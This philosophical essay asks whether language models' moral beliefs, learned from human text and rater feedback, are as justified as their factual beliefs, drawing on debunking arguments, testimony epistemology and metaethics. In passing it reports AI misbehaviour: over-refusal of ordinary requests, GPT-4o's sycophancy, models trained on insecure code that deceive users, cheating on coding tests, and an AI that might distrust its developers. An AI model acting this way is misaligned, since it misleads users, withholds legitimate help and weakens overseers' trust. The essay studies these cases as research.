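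In another case, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials dating from 1939, with a counterexample, and that other people had verified the result by the next morning. They could check the counterexample by calculation without knowing how the model had found it.

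Such discoveries can still depend on what people have written. Anthropic describes a result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude reached by combining several published papers. The Riemann hypothesis holds that certain zeros of this function all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. The papers were human testimony, but none of them stated this result.

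A proof checker tests whether a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions. It can correct a false belief about what follows, but it doesn't observe anything. Given the assumption that all swans are white, it would accept a proof that the swans in Perth are white, although they are black. People also have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Go Check Yourself therefore confirmed that Anthropic's proof was about Hilbert spaces and not about a broader class of spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s.

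### What corrects moral training?

Developers train a model's moral behaviour mainly with human ratings, written principles and ratings by other models. Human raters choose which of several answers they prefer. Written principles include the constitution that Anthropic published in 2026, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Other models rate answers against such principles. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained further on ratings from a model.

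People produce the first two signals directly and the third indirectly, since the rating model learned about right and wrong from human text and earlier human feedback. The checks on these signals are also human judgements. Developers compare raters with one another, revise principles that lead to answers they think are bad, and test whether a rating model agrees with people.

Training on these signals can be very effective. In a 2026 experiment at OpenAI, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model write conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, in 12 areas of life. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user can't find a study of turmeric and Crohn's disease that the assistant had cited earlier, and the criteria reward the assistant for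 withdrawing the claim.

The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests of safe and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Another model trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one for cheating on impossible coding tasks. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement, so the gains depended on the criteria. One drawback was that the model refused ordinary requests slightly more often, 2.7 per cent of the time instead of 1.5.

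Training a model on descriptions of good behaviour seems to have less effect. In experiments published in March 2026, OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. After further training on reasoning and coding, the two differed on questions similar to those in the documents but behaved about equally well in more realistic tests.

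The results on beneficial traits show that good behaviour can spread far beyond the situations used in training. They don't show that the trained values are correct, because bad behaviour spreads in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and deceive users. The 53 tests can't show whether the values are correct either, because their designers also had to decide what counts as good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and call the choice of values for advanced AI a normative question that needs public deliberation.

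Some of what the criteria reward can be checked independently. For example, a librarian could find out whether the turmeric study exists. But looking things up can't establish that the assistant should admit its mistake when the user would be happier with a reassuring answer.

In moral training, the closest equivalent to a failed test is a public failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and later said that a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings may have contributed. The complaints revealed a problem with the ratings only because users and staff already thought such flattery was bad. If they had all enjoyed it, OpenAI would have had no reason to withdraw the update. By contrast, Coscientist's heating command would have failed even if everyone had believed the command's name was correct.

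Nothing in current moral training plays that role without relying on someone's moral judgement. Contradictions between a model's verdicts come closest, because we can tell from logic alone that at least one verdict is wrong, but not which one.

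## If factual beliefs come from testimony, are they on a level with moral beliefs?

Current models can take in photographs, search the web and run programs, but they still get most of their beliefs from text that people wrote. The collapse argument starts from this fact. It takes a premise that debunkers use against human morality and applies it to everything a model believes:

1. A belief loses its justification if the best explanation of why someone holds it leaves out the fact that the belief is about.
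2. The distribution of human text best explains a model's factual beliefs, and this explanation leaves out the facts.
3. The distribution of human text also best explains a model's moral beliefs, and this explanation leaves out any moral facts.
4. So a model's factual and moral beliefs either both lose their justification or both keep it.

The asymmetry claim fails whether someone accepts all three premises or rejects the first. Someone who accepts all three should conclude that neither the model's factual beliefs nor its moral beliefs are justified. But it is hard to believe that a model has no justification for thinking that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Anyone who rejects the first premise to avoid that conclusion can no longer use it against the model's moral beliefs.

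The first premise is plausible in simple cases. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* gives the example of a man who tells us about a new species of bird. We then learn that he told us this because he is a pathological liar. This discovery isn't evidence that the bird doesn't exist, but it removes our reason to believe in it. Philosophers call such evidence *undermining*, whereas *rebutting* evidence shows that a belief is false. Clarke-Doane thinks it relatively uncontroversial that we can explain people's moral beliefs without implying that they are true. He calls this Harman's thesis, after Gilbert Harman. The dispute is over whether the thesis undermines those beliefs.

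The third premise assumes that models have moral beliefs. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that post-training may teach models only the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". Some models it tested chose actions that ranked low on a scale of moral development but justified them with reasoning that ranked high. If a model's stated principles don't guide its choices, they aren't beliefs as defined here. But other moral claims may well guide what a model does, and the argument needs only those.

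### Does text screen off the world?

A model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital because its training text says so, and the text says so because of parliament's decision. Explaining the belief by the text alone leaves out the decision that led to both.

A defender of the second premise could reply that the text *screens off* the world. Once we know what the text says, the fact itself tells us nothing more about what the model will believe:

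P(belief | text, fact) = P(belief | text)

This is true of a model trained only on text, but it doesn't make the fact irrelevant. Suppose a newspaper is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a dam held. A model trained on its report believes the report 98 per cent of the time and otherwise believes the opposite. If the paper says "held", the chance that the model believes it is 0.98, whatever happened to the dam. But if we don't know what the paper says, the dam makes a large difference:

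P(model believes it held | it held) = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884

P(model believes it held | it broke) = 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.116

The same is true of a woman watching from the river bank. The light reaching her eyes screens off the dam from her belief, since a perfect hologram would lead her to believe the same thing. If screening off were enough to debunk a belief, it would debunk every belief based on sight, including the newspaper reporter's. The argument would then be a general scepticism about the senses, with no special bearing on language models.

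The second premise is therefore false wherever the facts help to explain the text. The third is false only if moral facts help to explain what people write about right and wrong, and the collapse argument gives no reason to think the two cases are alike. Its more modest point is still correct: pretraining applies the same loss to a sentence about rivers and a sentence about promises, so any difference between them must come from somewhere else.

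### How testimony passes on knowledge

People also depend on testimony for most of what they know. David Hume wrote of testimony that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" (quoted in Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*). He thought we trust reports because experience has shown us that they usually match the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who follow him hold that a hearer needs good reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony.

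C. A. J. Coady objected that hardly anyone could meet this condition. To check what Alice says, I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may have to ask Carly, who may send me back to Alice. No one has time to verify much of history or medicine for themselves, either. Coady's own view goes back to Thomas Reid, who held that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, just as we may trust our eyes. Critics think this view makes it too easy to be gullible, for example about an anonymous blog.

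Hardwig (1985) observed in *Epistemic Dependence* that he believed many things without having evidence for them. As Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, for him to do so in general. A model that has read about the Moon's distance without measuring it is in the same position as nearly everyone.

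The people along a chain of testimony don't even need to know that what they pass on is true. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. When she teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, they seem to gain knowledge from her that she doesn't have herself. If that is right, a quiz writer who copies "Canberra" without caring whether it is true can still help pass on knowledge, as long as his statement is reliable.

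### What a model lacks

A human hearer can check some reports for herself. A child who is told that there are biscuits in the tin can open it, and finding them there gives her some reason to trust the same person about Jupiter. A model trained only on text has no such experience, so it fails Hume's condition that trust in testimony must rest on it. A three-year-old arguably fails the condition too, and Hume's critics treat this as an objection to it, since three-year-olds do learn from their parents.

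Hearers can also heed warnings. In another of Lackey's cases, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn's belief is true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. A model in training can be much like Quinn. Slocum and colleagues' model came to believe most of the planted claims despite the warnings on the documents. The comparison isn't exact, because models learn slightly more from sources that have proved reliable.

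Some philosophers think the value of testimony lies in the relationship between speaker and hearer. On the *assurance view*, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open gives you a kind of guarantee, which helps to justify your belief. Hardly anyone who wrote a model's training text was giving the model a guarantee, so the model is more like an eavesdropper. But Lackey imagines Evelyn, who overhears your friend and knows as much about him as you do. It is hard to see why her belief is less justified than yours.

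A model may also be unable to reflect on its reasons as people can. Hila (2025) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models can supply reliable information but not the reflective justification that, on this account, knowledge requires. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list other differences, including experience, motivation and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects that comparing people and models stage by stage already assumes that they work in comparable ways.

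These differences between models and people are real, but they apply to a model's factual beliefs as much as to its moral beliefs. For example, if a model can't reflect on why lying is wrong, it also can't reflect on why Canberra is the capital.

### One link further back

A defender of the asymmetry claim can accept all this and argue that the difference lies in the people who wrote the text. The first people to report that parliament had chosen Canberra had excellent source contact. If Street and Joyce are right, the first people to say that promises are binding had no comparable contact with a moral fact, since evolution would have led them to say so whether or not it was true. The model would then inherit good source contact for its belief about Canberra but none for its belief about promises.

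This reply seems to me correct as far as it goes, but it changes the asymmetry claim. The important boundary is now between subjects where the authors had good source contact and subjects where they didn't, rather than between factual and moral subjects. Some factual subjects belong to the second group.

Herodotus wrote that the Persian army that invaded Greece had 1.7 million foot soldiers. He was a small child during the invasion, and modern historians think the army was far smaller. For centuries, doctors reported that bleeding their patients cured fevers. They had seen patients recover, but not what would have happened to the same patients without the bleeding. A model trained only on their books would have learned a false belief about medicine from eyewitnesses.

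Good source contact doesn't require anyone to see the fact. Nobody has been to the centre of the Earth, but in 1936 Inge Lehmann inferred from the way earthquake waves arrived at distant instruments that the Earth has an inner core. A different core would have changed the recordings.

Mathematics is a harder case. Joyce thinks that arithmetic escapes debunking because believing that 1 + 1 = 2 was useful only because it is true. Clarke-Doane imagines a creature that believes 1 + 1 = 0, sees one lion on its left and another on its right, and is killed when it walks out. He argues that the creature was harmed because there were two lions. Logic alone takes us from "one on the left and a different one on the right" to "two", without any claim about numbers as objects. If numbers play no part in the explanation, contact with them is as mysterious as contact with moral facts. A debunker who wants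 to keep arithmetic must then justify it by something other than contact, such as proof, and explain why morality has no equivalent.

Sources also differ in how much contact they have with moral matters. Erich Jones adapts an example about Jimmy, who sits on a hiring committee with several women. They notice when an applicant is being sexist and he doesn't, so he relies on their judgement. Part of what they notice is factual, such as a tone of voice, but Jimmy also seems to learn something moral from them.

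Timothy Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, goes further and denies that moral reports are at any special disadvantage. A common objection to moral knowledge is that if you had grown up in a society that accepted slavery, you would have accepted it too. Williamson replies that if you had grown up among people who believed the Earth was flat, you would have believed that, and yet you know that it is round. Someone who knows that slavery is wrong can say that the slave society is morally backward, just as we can say that flat-earthers don't rely on real experts. He also thinks that a morally competent witness can sometimes see that a kick was wrong, just as a psychologically competent one can see that it was deliberate, which would mean that the first people to make moral reports were witnesses too.

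Williamson's parallel is effective against the argument from upbringing, but less so against the argument from source contact. We can describe how the Earth's shape affected what people believed: a ship's hull disappears below the horizon before its mast, and a flat-earther can see this from a harbour. To describe how a kick's wrongness affected the witness, we have to assume that she is morally competent. Williamson would say that we make a similar assumption whenever we credit anyone with recognising anything. He also claims only that *if* there are moral truths, nothing special prevents us from knowing them.

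### Moral testimony all the way down

Tristram McPherson raised a related objection in 2020. Testimony is generally good evidence only if the speaker knows what she is talking about, so moral knowledge can't come from testimony "all the way down"; somebody must first have got it another way.

Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that this dismissal is too quick. He considers the view that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. If people learn morality only from others, that would explain why there are mathematical prodigies but apparently no moral ones. A gifted child may do original mathematics at ten, but no child has written a great work of ethics, and we don't ask children for moral advice.

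Jones imagines the first moral speaker, Ugg, telling Grugg that it is wrong to harm other cave dwellers. Nobody has told Ugg this, so on the view Jones is considering, Ugg has no justification for it, which raises the question of how Grugg could get one. Jones answers with cases from Lackey, including one about Hans. After Hans has brain surgery, the hospital wrongly tells him that he will hallucinate trees. He then sees a real tree in the park and tells Bruno, who doesn't know about the surgery. Hans should doubt his eyes, so his belief is unjustified, but Bruno's belief seems justified. A speaker can therefore give a hearer a justification that the speaker lacks. Jones says Ugg only has to be reliable for Grugg to gain moral knowledge.

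Jones treats the question of how Ugg could be reliable as a separate problem that every theory of moral knowledge faces, including theories that rely on intuition or perception. That is a fair answer to McPherson, but source contact was supposed to provide reliability, and Lackey's cases always include some contact. Hans's eyes were working, and the teacher's textbooks came from biologists who had studied fossils. Ugg's story does not yet include anything comparable to the tree. Jones's account could give a model some justification for its moral beliefs, much like a child's for believing her teacher, but it leaves open whether those beliefs track anything.

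He also discusses *justification laundering*. If Ugg tells Grugg something without justification and later hears it back from Grugg, Ugg seems to have gained a justification from nothing. Something similar could happen if one model invents a claim, people publish it, and developers train the next model on the result. The second model would have testimony for the claim, but the published copies would add no new information about whether it is true.

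### The web of truth

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason for the asymmetry between factual and moral beliefs that doesn't depend on source contact. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that "all the true things are connected in the world" and that lies don't fit in. If so, a model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps in its training text and correct mistakes.

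Queloz illustrates this with an example from Nicholas Rescher. A grid of nine squares contains a single x. Suppose we know that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row, the middle column or the right-hand square of the middle row. Nobody has told us whether it is in the right-hand column, but we can work out that it isn't, because it must be in the middle row and we have ruled out the right-hand square there.

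False beliefs can spread through the same connections. Suppose a model correctly believes that Paris is west of Prague. It can infer that either Paris is west of Prague or bees don't make honey, since an "or" statement is true if one part is true. If the model then comes to believe that Paris is not west of Prague but keeps the "or" statement, it must conclude that bees don't make honey. Rescher names this danger after the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. A careful reasoner would avoid it by dropping the "or" statement, because its only support was the belief about Paris.

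Queloz also compares a model to a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Their story is likely to conflict eventually with something she has established, and she can then reconsider everything they told her. This works less well for errors with few connections to other claims, such as the old chromosome count. Queloz accepts that two sets of claims may be equally coherent, and suggests that developers could then give extra weight to especially trustworthy sources.

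Moral truths may not fit together in this way. According to *value pluralism*, there are many distinct values, some of them conflict, and no common scale settles every conflict. Suppose a friend asks whether her late father ever regretted leaving the family, and you know that he didn't. Honesty is a reason to tell her, and kindness is a reason not to. The two values can conflict without either being a mistake, whereas if two atlases give different locations for Prague, at least one is wrong. If you lie to your friend, you may regret the dishonesty even if you think you chose rightly.

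If pluralists are right, a model can't work out a missing value from the others the way we worked out the position of the x. It might even make its moral beliefs less accurate by removing conflicts it should keep. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that generates a hundred considerations for a situation, such as honesty or a friend's well-being, and scores how relevant each one is. He agrees that it can represent conflicts between values, but thinks it is no better able than other models to go beyond its training data.

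Defenders of moral theory can reply that moral truths do form a system. Utilitarians believe there is only one basic value, so every apparent conflict is a question of what produces more of it. Kantians can argue that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so two duties that you can't both fulfil were never both real duties. Defenders can also point out that the sciences are less unified than Amodei's remark suggests. Nancy Cartwright, for example, describes science as a patchwork of models rather than a pyramid resting on physics. Queloz replies that these models still describe one material world, and that values have no equivalent.

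Even a pluralist can accept many moral inferences. "Honesty counts in favour of telling her" and "kindness counts against it" don't contradict each other, and each has consequences for other cases. People have also exposed moral errors by pointing out inconsistencies, as Frederick Douglass did in 1852 when he asked what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave in a country that celebrated liberty. A model could find the same tension in American writing of the period. But some defenders of slavery also made their views more consistent, by denying that the principle of liberty applied to slaves. Queloz's argument therefore seems to support a difference of degree, with moral beliefs constraining one another more loosely than beliefs about geography do.

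A recent experiment shows that training a model to argue well doesn't necessarily improve its moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model argued about moral dilemmas, compared its own arguments in pairs, and was rewarded according to the results. It became more decisive but also more pliable, and its moral judgement on separate benchmarks did not improve. This doesn't refute Amodei, because the rewards came from the model's own opinion of its arguments and added no new information.

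### If moral truths could not have been false

The argument from source contact suggests that people would have held the same moral beliefs even if the moral facts had been different. This is a claim about sensitivity, which is as hard to test for necessary moral truths as for arithmetic. If cruelty for fun is wrong in every possible world, then on the standard account the belief that it is wrong is automatically sensitive.

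In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) distinguish basic moral truths, which are about what makes something wrong, from particular ones. "Cruelty for fun is wrong" would be basic, and "what the guard did on Tuesday was wrong" is particular. Beliefs about particular cases can be sensitive in the ordinary way. If the guard had left the prisoner alone, there would have been no report, and a model would not have learned that he did wrong. In this respect, a model's belief about the guard is as well connected to events as its belief about Canberra, so the difficulty concerns only the basic truths.

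A debunker could argue that people would presumably still condemn cruelty even if, impossibly, it were fine. But Clarke-Doane points out that many harmless beliefs would also persist if they were false. For example, we would still believe in chairs even if atoms arranged in the shape of a chair somehow didn't make up a chair.

Appealing to safety doesn't obviously help either. Debunkers often say that evolution was bound to give us certain moral beliefs. If so, we could not easily have had different ones, and if those beliefs are true, they could not easily have been false, so they are safe as well.

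This defence works less well for models, because developers could easily have chosen different text or different raters. Clarke-Doane and Baras also accept Williamson's point that a method's errors on similar questions count against a belief. If a model's method is "learn morality from whatever text the developers supply", the model could easily have learned something false. It could just as easily have learned a false but plausible factual claim, as the planted baking temperature showed. On this test, a model's moral and factual beliefs differ less than the argument from source contact suggests.

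Clarke-Doane and Baras defend the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. If they are right, learning where our moral beliefs came from doesn't undermine them. Korman and Locke (2023) reply in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking* that some versions of the principle miss clear cases of undermining.

Suppose a village has always made its children believe that 8633 = 89 × 97, because the founder thought the numbers were lucky. The equation could not have been false, and no villager could easily have doubted it. Yet a villager who learns the origin of her belief should surely do the multiplication before relying on it. Clarke-Doane and Baras could answer that the founder might just as easily have chosen a false equation, so the method was unsafe. Others conclude that what matters is whether the facts help explain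 the belief, a view close to the first premise of the collapse argument.

### What may a debunker assume?

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, asks whether someone who makes a debunking argument may assume anything about morality. The argument needs the premise that true moral beliefs differ from evolutionarily useful ones. This is plausible because, for instance, morality doesn't require us to have as many babies as possible, but that is itself a moral claim. If the debunker may use such claims, so may her opponents, who can start from the claim that pain is bad and correct their other moral beliefs from there. If nobody may use them, the debunker can't show that the true beliefs and the useful ones differ, so she has no evidence that we are mistaken.

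An obvious objection is that we can recognise a bad method without knowing the right answers. Suppose someone who knows nothing about American politics tries to identify the nineteenth president by drawing a name from a hat containing 45 names. Her chance of success is about 2 per cent, and she can see that the method is bad without knowing who the nineteenth president was. Vavova replies that this person does know that the hat has no connection with who held the office. To know that evolution similarly has no connection with morality, we would have to know something about what morality requires.

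The dilemma applies equally to language models. Suppose a researcher argues that human text is an unreliable guide to morality because so much of it defended slavery. She can count this as an error only by relying on her own belief that slavery was wrong. If she may rely on that belief, she can also use it to identify the authors who were right about slavery early and give more weight to what they wrote on other subjects. If she sets aside all her moral beliefs, she cannot tell whether the text leads a model towards the moral truth or away from it.

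Vavova concludes that the debunker has given us no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. She doesn't claim to have shown that they are true. Korman and Locke's *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020) rejects a family of replies that includes some of her earlier work.

Correcting a factual error requires background assumptions too. To correct the human chromosome count, Tjio and Levan had to assume that their microscope worked and that they could count, but neither assumption was about how many chromosomes people have. A researcher who corrects a moral text, however, has to rely on other moral beliefs, which she may also have learned from text.

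## Does the answer depend on what moral facts are?

A model may inherit good source contact for its beliefs about Canberra and none for its moral beliefs. Whether it does depends partly on what moral facts are. This is a question in *metaethics*, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. For example, a model may believe that slavery is wrong because it learned this from histories, abolitionist pamphlets and the memoirs of people who escaped slavery, and because human raters later rewarded answers that agreed. Philosophers give at least five accounts of what would make this belief true.

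| Position | What makes it true that slavery is wrong |
|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | A moral fact that is not part of the natural world and causes nothing |
| Naturalist realism | Natural facts, such as the suffering of enslaved people |
| Humean constructivism | The values of a particular person or group |
| Kantian constructivism | Something that everyone who acts for reasons is committed to |
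| Expressivism | No fact, because the sentence expresses disapproval |

### If moral facts cause nothing

According to non-naturalist realism, slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, but its wrongness doesn't cause anything. When people saw a whipping, felt horror and wrote about it, the report chain started with the whipping and the horror, not with the moral fact. Moral text is therefore evidence of what people felt and thought, and it is evidence of moral truth only if something else makes their thoughts match the truth.

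Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain this match and offers an evolutionary explanation. Two things can go together without either causing the other. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. Enoch's answer is called a *third-factor* explanation because it has the same shape, with survival in the place of air pressure:

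1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, such as the belief that survival is good.
3. So selection pushed people towards some true moral beliefs, although the truth of those beliefs did not cause them.

Slaveholding societies survived for thousands of years, and opinion then turned against slavery within a few generations, much too fast for evolution to be the cause. A defender of the evolutionary explanation can say that evolution supplied decent starting points, such as the belief that pain is bad, and that people reasoned from these to the conclusion that slavery is wrong. But people also reasoned their way to defences of slavery. Michael Huemer takes the convergence of many cultures on liberal values as evidence that people have been discovering moral truths. According to Arvan's *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*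 (2021), Nathan Cofnas instead attributes the convergence to self-interest, which does not track truth. Arvan thinks Cofnas's explanation has a gap.

Erik Wielenberg uses a different third factor, evolved mental abilities such as reason, according to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. These abilities lead people to believe that they have rights, and if there are any rights at all, having the abilities also gives people those rights.

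Neither explanation applies directly to a model. Training favours low loss, and nobody thinks low loss is good in the way survival is. But if human moral beliefs are usually true, a model that copies them accurately will usually be right too, just as it can learn about a dam from a reliable newspaper. Wielenberg's explanation applies less well to a model's beliefs about itself. A model might believe "I have rights" only because people write this about themselves. If it lacks the abilities that guarantee rights, that belief is false, even though the same training gave it a true belief about the rights of enslaved people.

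Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, objects that third-factor explanations fail his requirement of independent evidence. If you learned that a drug had impaired your mathematical reasoning, you could estimate the damage using what you know about pharmacology, but not using your own calculations. Koon argues that, similarly, we may not rely on the belief that survival or well-being is good when assessing whether our moral beliefs are reliable. He also rejects Vavova's claim that a debunker must assume something about morality, arguing that the evolution of our moral instincts was enough like a roulette wheel to make them unreliable guides.

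Koon's requirement is much easier to meet for factual beliefs. Someone who doubts newspaper reports about a dam can go and look at the dam. If Koon is right about the requirement, the asymmetry claim is strongest under non-naturalist realism.

### If suffering and injustice are moral facts

Naturalists think moral facts can be causes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe a test proposed by Nicholas Sturgeon. If something is irrelevant to the explanation of an event, the event would have happened without it. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly, so its badness is relevant. Sturgeon also thinks the badness of slavery helps explain where and when the movement began. Slavery was ancient, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain,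 France, and French- and English-speaking North America. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he explains this by arguing that North American slavery was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

In *Moral realism*, Railton (1986) also holds that facts about what is right can help cause what people believe and do. On his account, a society that ignores some people's interests makes them discontented, even if they don't consider their treatment unjust. Their discontent then pressures the society to change its norms. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 fits this pattern.

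If moral naturalists are right, Olaudah Equiano, who published an account of his enslavement in 1789, witnessed the facts that made slavery wrong. A model trained on his book learns from the testimony of someone who observed those facts, so the asymmetry between factual and moral training becomes a matter of degree. Moral testimony is still less reliable than factual testimony. Slaveholders had a financial interest in describing slavery as kind, and several American states banned teaching enslaved people to read, so the people who knew slavery most directly left the fewest books.

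Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of anything. A historian could explain abolition by whippings, revolts, sugar prices and religious revivals without mentioning injustice. Naturalists can answer that the injustice consists in facts such as the whippings, so the historian has already mentioned it. Williamson goes further and suggests that wrongness may be a better candidate than the physical details for the cause of a witness's belief that a beating was wrong. If the overseer had used a cane instead of a strap, the witness would still have thought the beating wrong.

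Even a real cause may leave few traces in what people write. Slavery was unjust throughout the centuries when most writers accepted it. In *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, a reviewer of Cohen's work worries that knowing an institution is unjust may barely help us predict whether it will survive. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable, a claim 80,000 Hours discussed in an interview with the historian Christopher Brown. If MacAskill is right, a model could easily have learned from writers who took slavery for granted, even though slavery would have been just as cruel.

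Street has a different objection to naturalism. People have to use moral judgements shaped by evolution to decide that wrongness consists in causing suffering rather than, say, in disobeying one's superiors. Training text contains much evidence that slavery caused suffering, but this does not establish that causing suffering is what makes something wrong. Williamson has a partial answer. What "wrong" refers to depends on how people use the word, and he thinks the correct interpretation is arguably the one on which speakers express the most knowledge. On that view, people's use of "wrong" could not be wholly unrelated to wrongness, and a model that learned the word from them would inherit the connection. People could still be mistaken about any particular practice.

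### If moral truth depends on a valuer

Street herself is a Humean constructivist, who holds that what a person ought to do follows from that person's values and the facts. Someone who values freedom for everyone is therefore committed to opposing slavery, even if they haven't noticed. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare morality on such views to etiquette. We don't worry that evolution has misled us about table manners, because our attitudes determine what good manners are.

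If people's values partly determine the moral truth, source contact is about as good for morality as it is for the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, which legislators knew because they had chosen it. People also write about their values all the time, so a model might even have better evidence about morality than about the centre of the Earth, which would reverse the asymmetry. The model could not simply count opinions, though, because people often fail to see what their values imply. This view also implies that a perfectly consistent slaveholder who cared only about his own freedom would be making no moral mistake, which many philosophers consider a good reason to reject it.

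It is also unclear whose values matter when a model holds a moral belief. If its belief that slavery is wrong is about what follows from *human* values, the belief can be true or false, and human text is excellent evidence. If it is about what follows from the model's *own* values, training produces both the belief and the values that make it true. Suppose developers trained a model to value obedience above all else. It might then be true, for that model, that it ought to help a slaveholder find a runaway. Retraining the model would change what is morally true for it rather than correct a mistake, though the developers' own values would give them good reason to retrain it.

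Dale and Saad doubt that constructivists can fully escape debunking. Suppose moral truths are whatever people would still accept after reflecting with full information, and a man believes that wasting food is always wrong. If he would give up this belief on learning how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution is evidence that it is false. Constructivists also need to defend their claim that moral truth depends on attitudes. That claim is not itself supposed to depend on anyone's attitudes, and evolution might have misled us about it.

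Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard derive morality from agency. Very roughly, someone who pursues a goal because she has chosen it treats her own power of choice as a source of value. Other people have the same power, so to be consistent, she must value it in them too, which she can't do while enslaving them. If this argument works, a slaveholder contradicts himself no matter what he cares about.

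Testimony would then matter little. A model might find the argument in one of Korsgaard's books, but it could check the steps for itself, as it can with a proof. The asymmetry claim would fail because reasoning could correct moral beliefs without any source contact. But philosophers disagree about whether the argument works. Street, for example, thinks that no particular values follow from agency alone. And if a model is not an agent in Korsgaard's sense, the argument would not bind it, though the model might still know what binds people.

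### If moral claims express attitudes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, one explanation of persistent moral disagreement is that moral claims do not report facts. Expressivists think that someone who says "Slavery is wrong" is voicing disapproval. If they are right, moral text is evidence of what its writers approved and disapproved of. The asymmetry claim is then correct in a sense, because only factual training can bring a model closer to the truth, but moral training does not miss any moral truth, because there is none.

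A model can still be right or wrong about people's attitudes and about the facts those attitudes are based on. A reader who tolerated slavery because he thought enslaved people were contented would have reason to reconsider after reading Equiano.

Expressivism also ties moral belief to motivation. To oppose slavery, a model would have to be disposed to act against it, for instance by refusing to help a trafficker. A model that merely produced the right sentence would not hold the moral belief. Yudkowsky's argument about what a system wants would therefore also apply to its moral beliefs.

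Some expressivists, called quasi-realists, try to keep everything people ordinarily say about morality, including that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Dale and Saad point out that this may expose their view to debunking arguments again. The more a quasi-realist sounds like a realist, the more she has to explain why arguments against realism don't apply to her.

Realists may also face a version of the expressivist's practical question. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if we know many moral truths, knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. A model could know that it ought to report the trafficker and still have to decide whether to report him.

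### Debunking arguments and AI values

Developers have to choose a model's values before philosophers settle any of this. Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments bear on this choice even if they are unsound, because they affect how confident we should be in our values. If human values were hopelessly mistaken, developers would not know what to aim for. Telling an AI to follow whichever moral theory is true would not help, because the decision to do so also rests on a value judgement. Narrower debunking arguments, such as those against revenge or favouring our own species, might instead help developers choose better values. A forum post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, uses evolution in nearly the opposite way, as a proposed means of defining human values.

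A capable AI could also come across debunking arguments on its own. A model that believes slavery is wrong might notice that different raters would have trained it to believe the opposite, and lose confidence in its belief. Dale and Saad think that developers could not prevent this by removing the arguments from the training text, because their premises appear throughout it. A system that noticed the arguments were missing might conclude that its developers were hiding a good one. Training it to accept only sound debunking arguments is also risky. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason.

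They conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly would not be enough to fix a system that was already dangerous.

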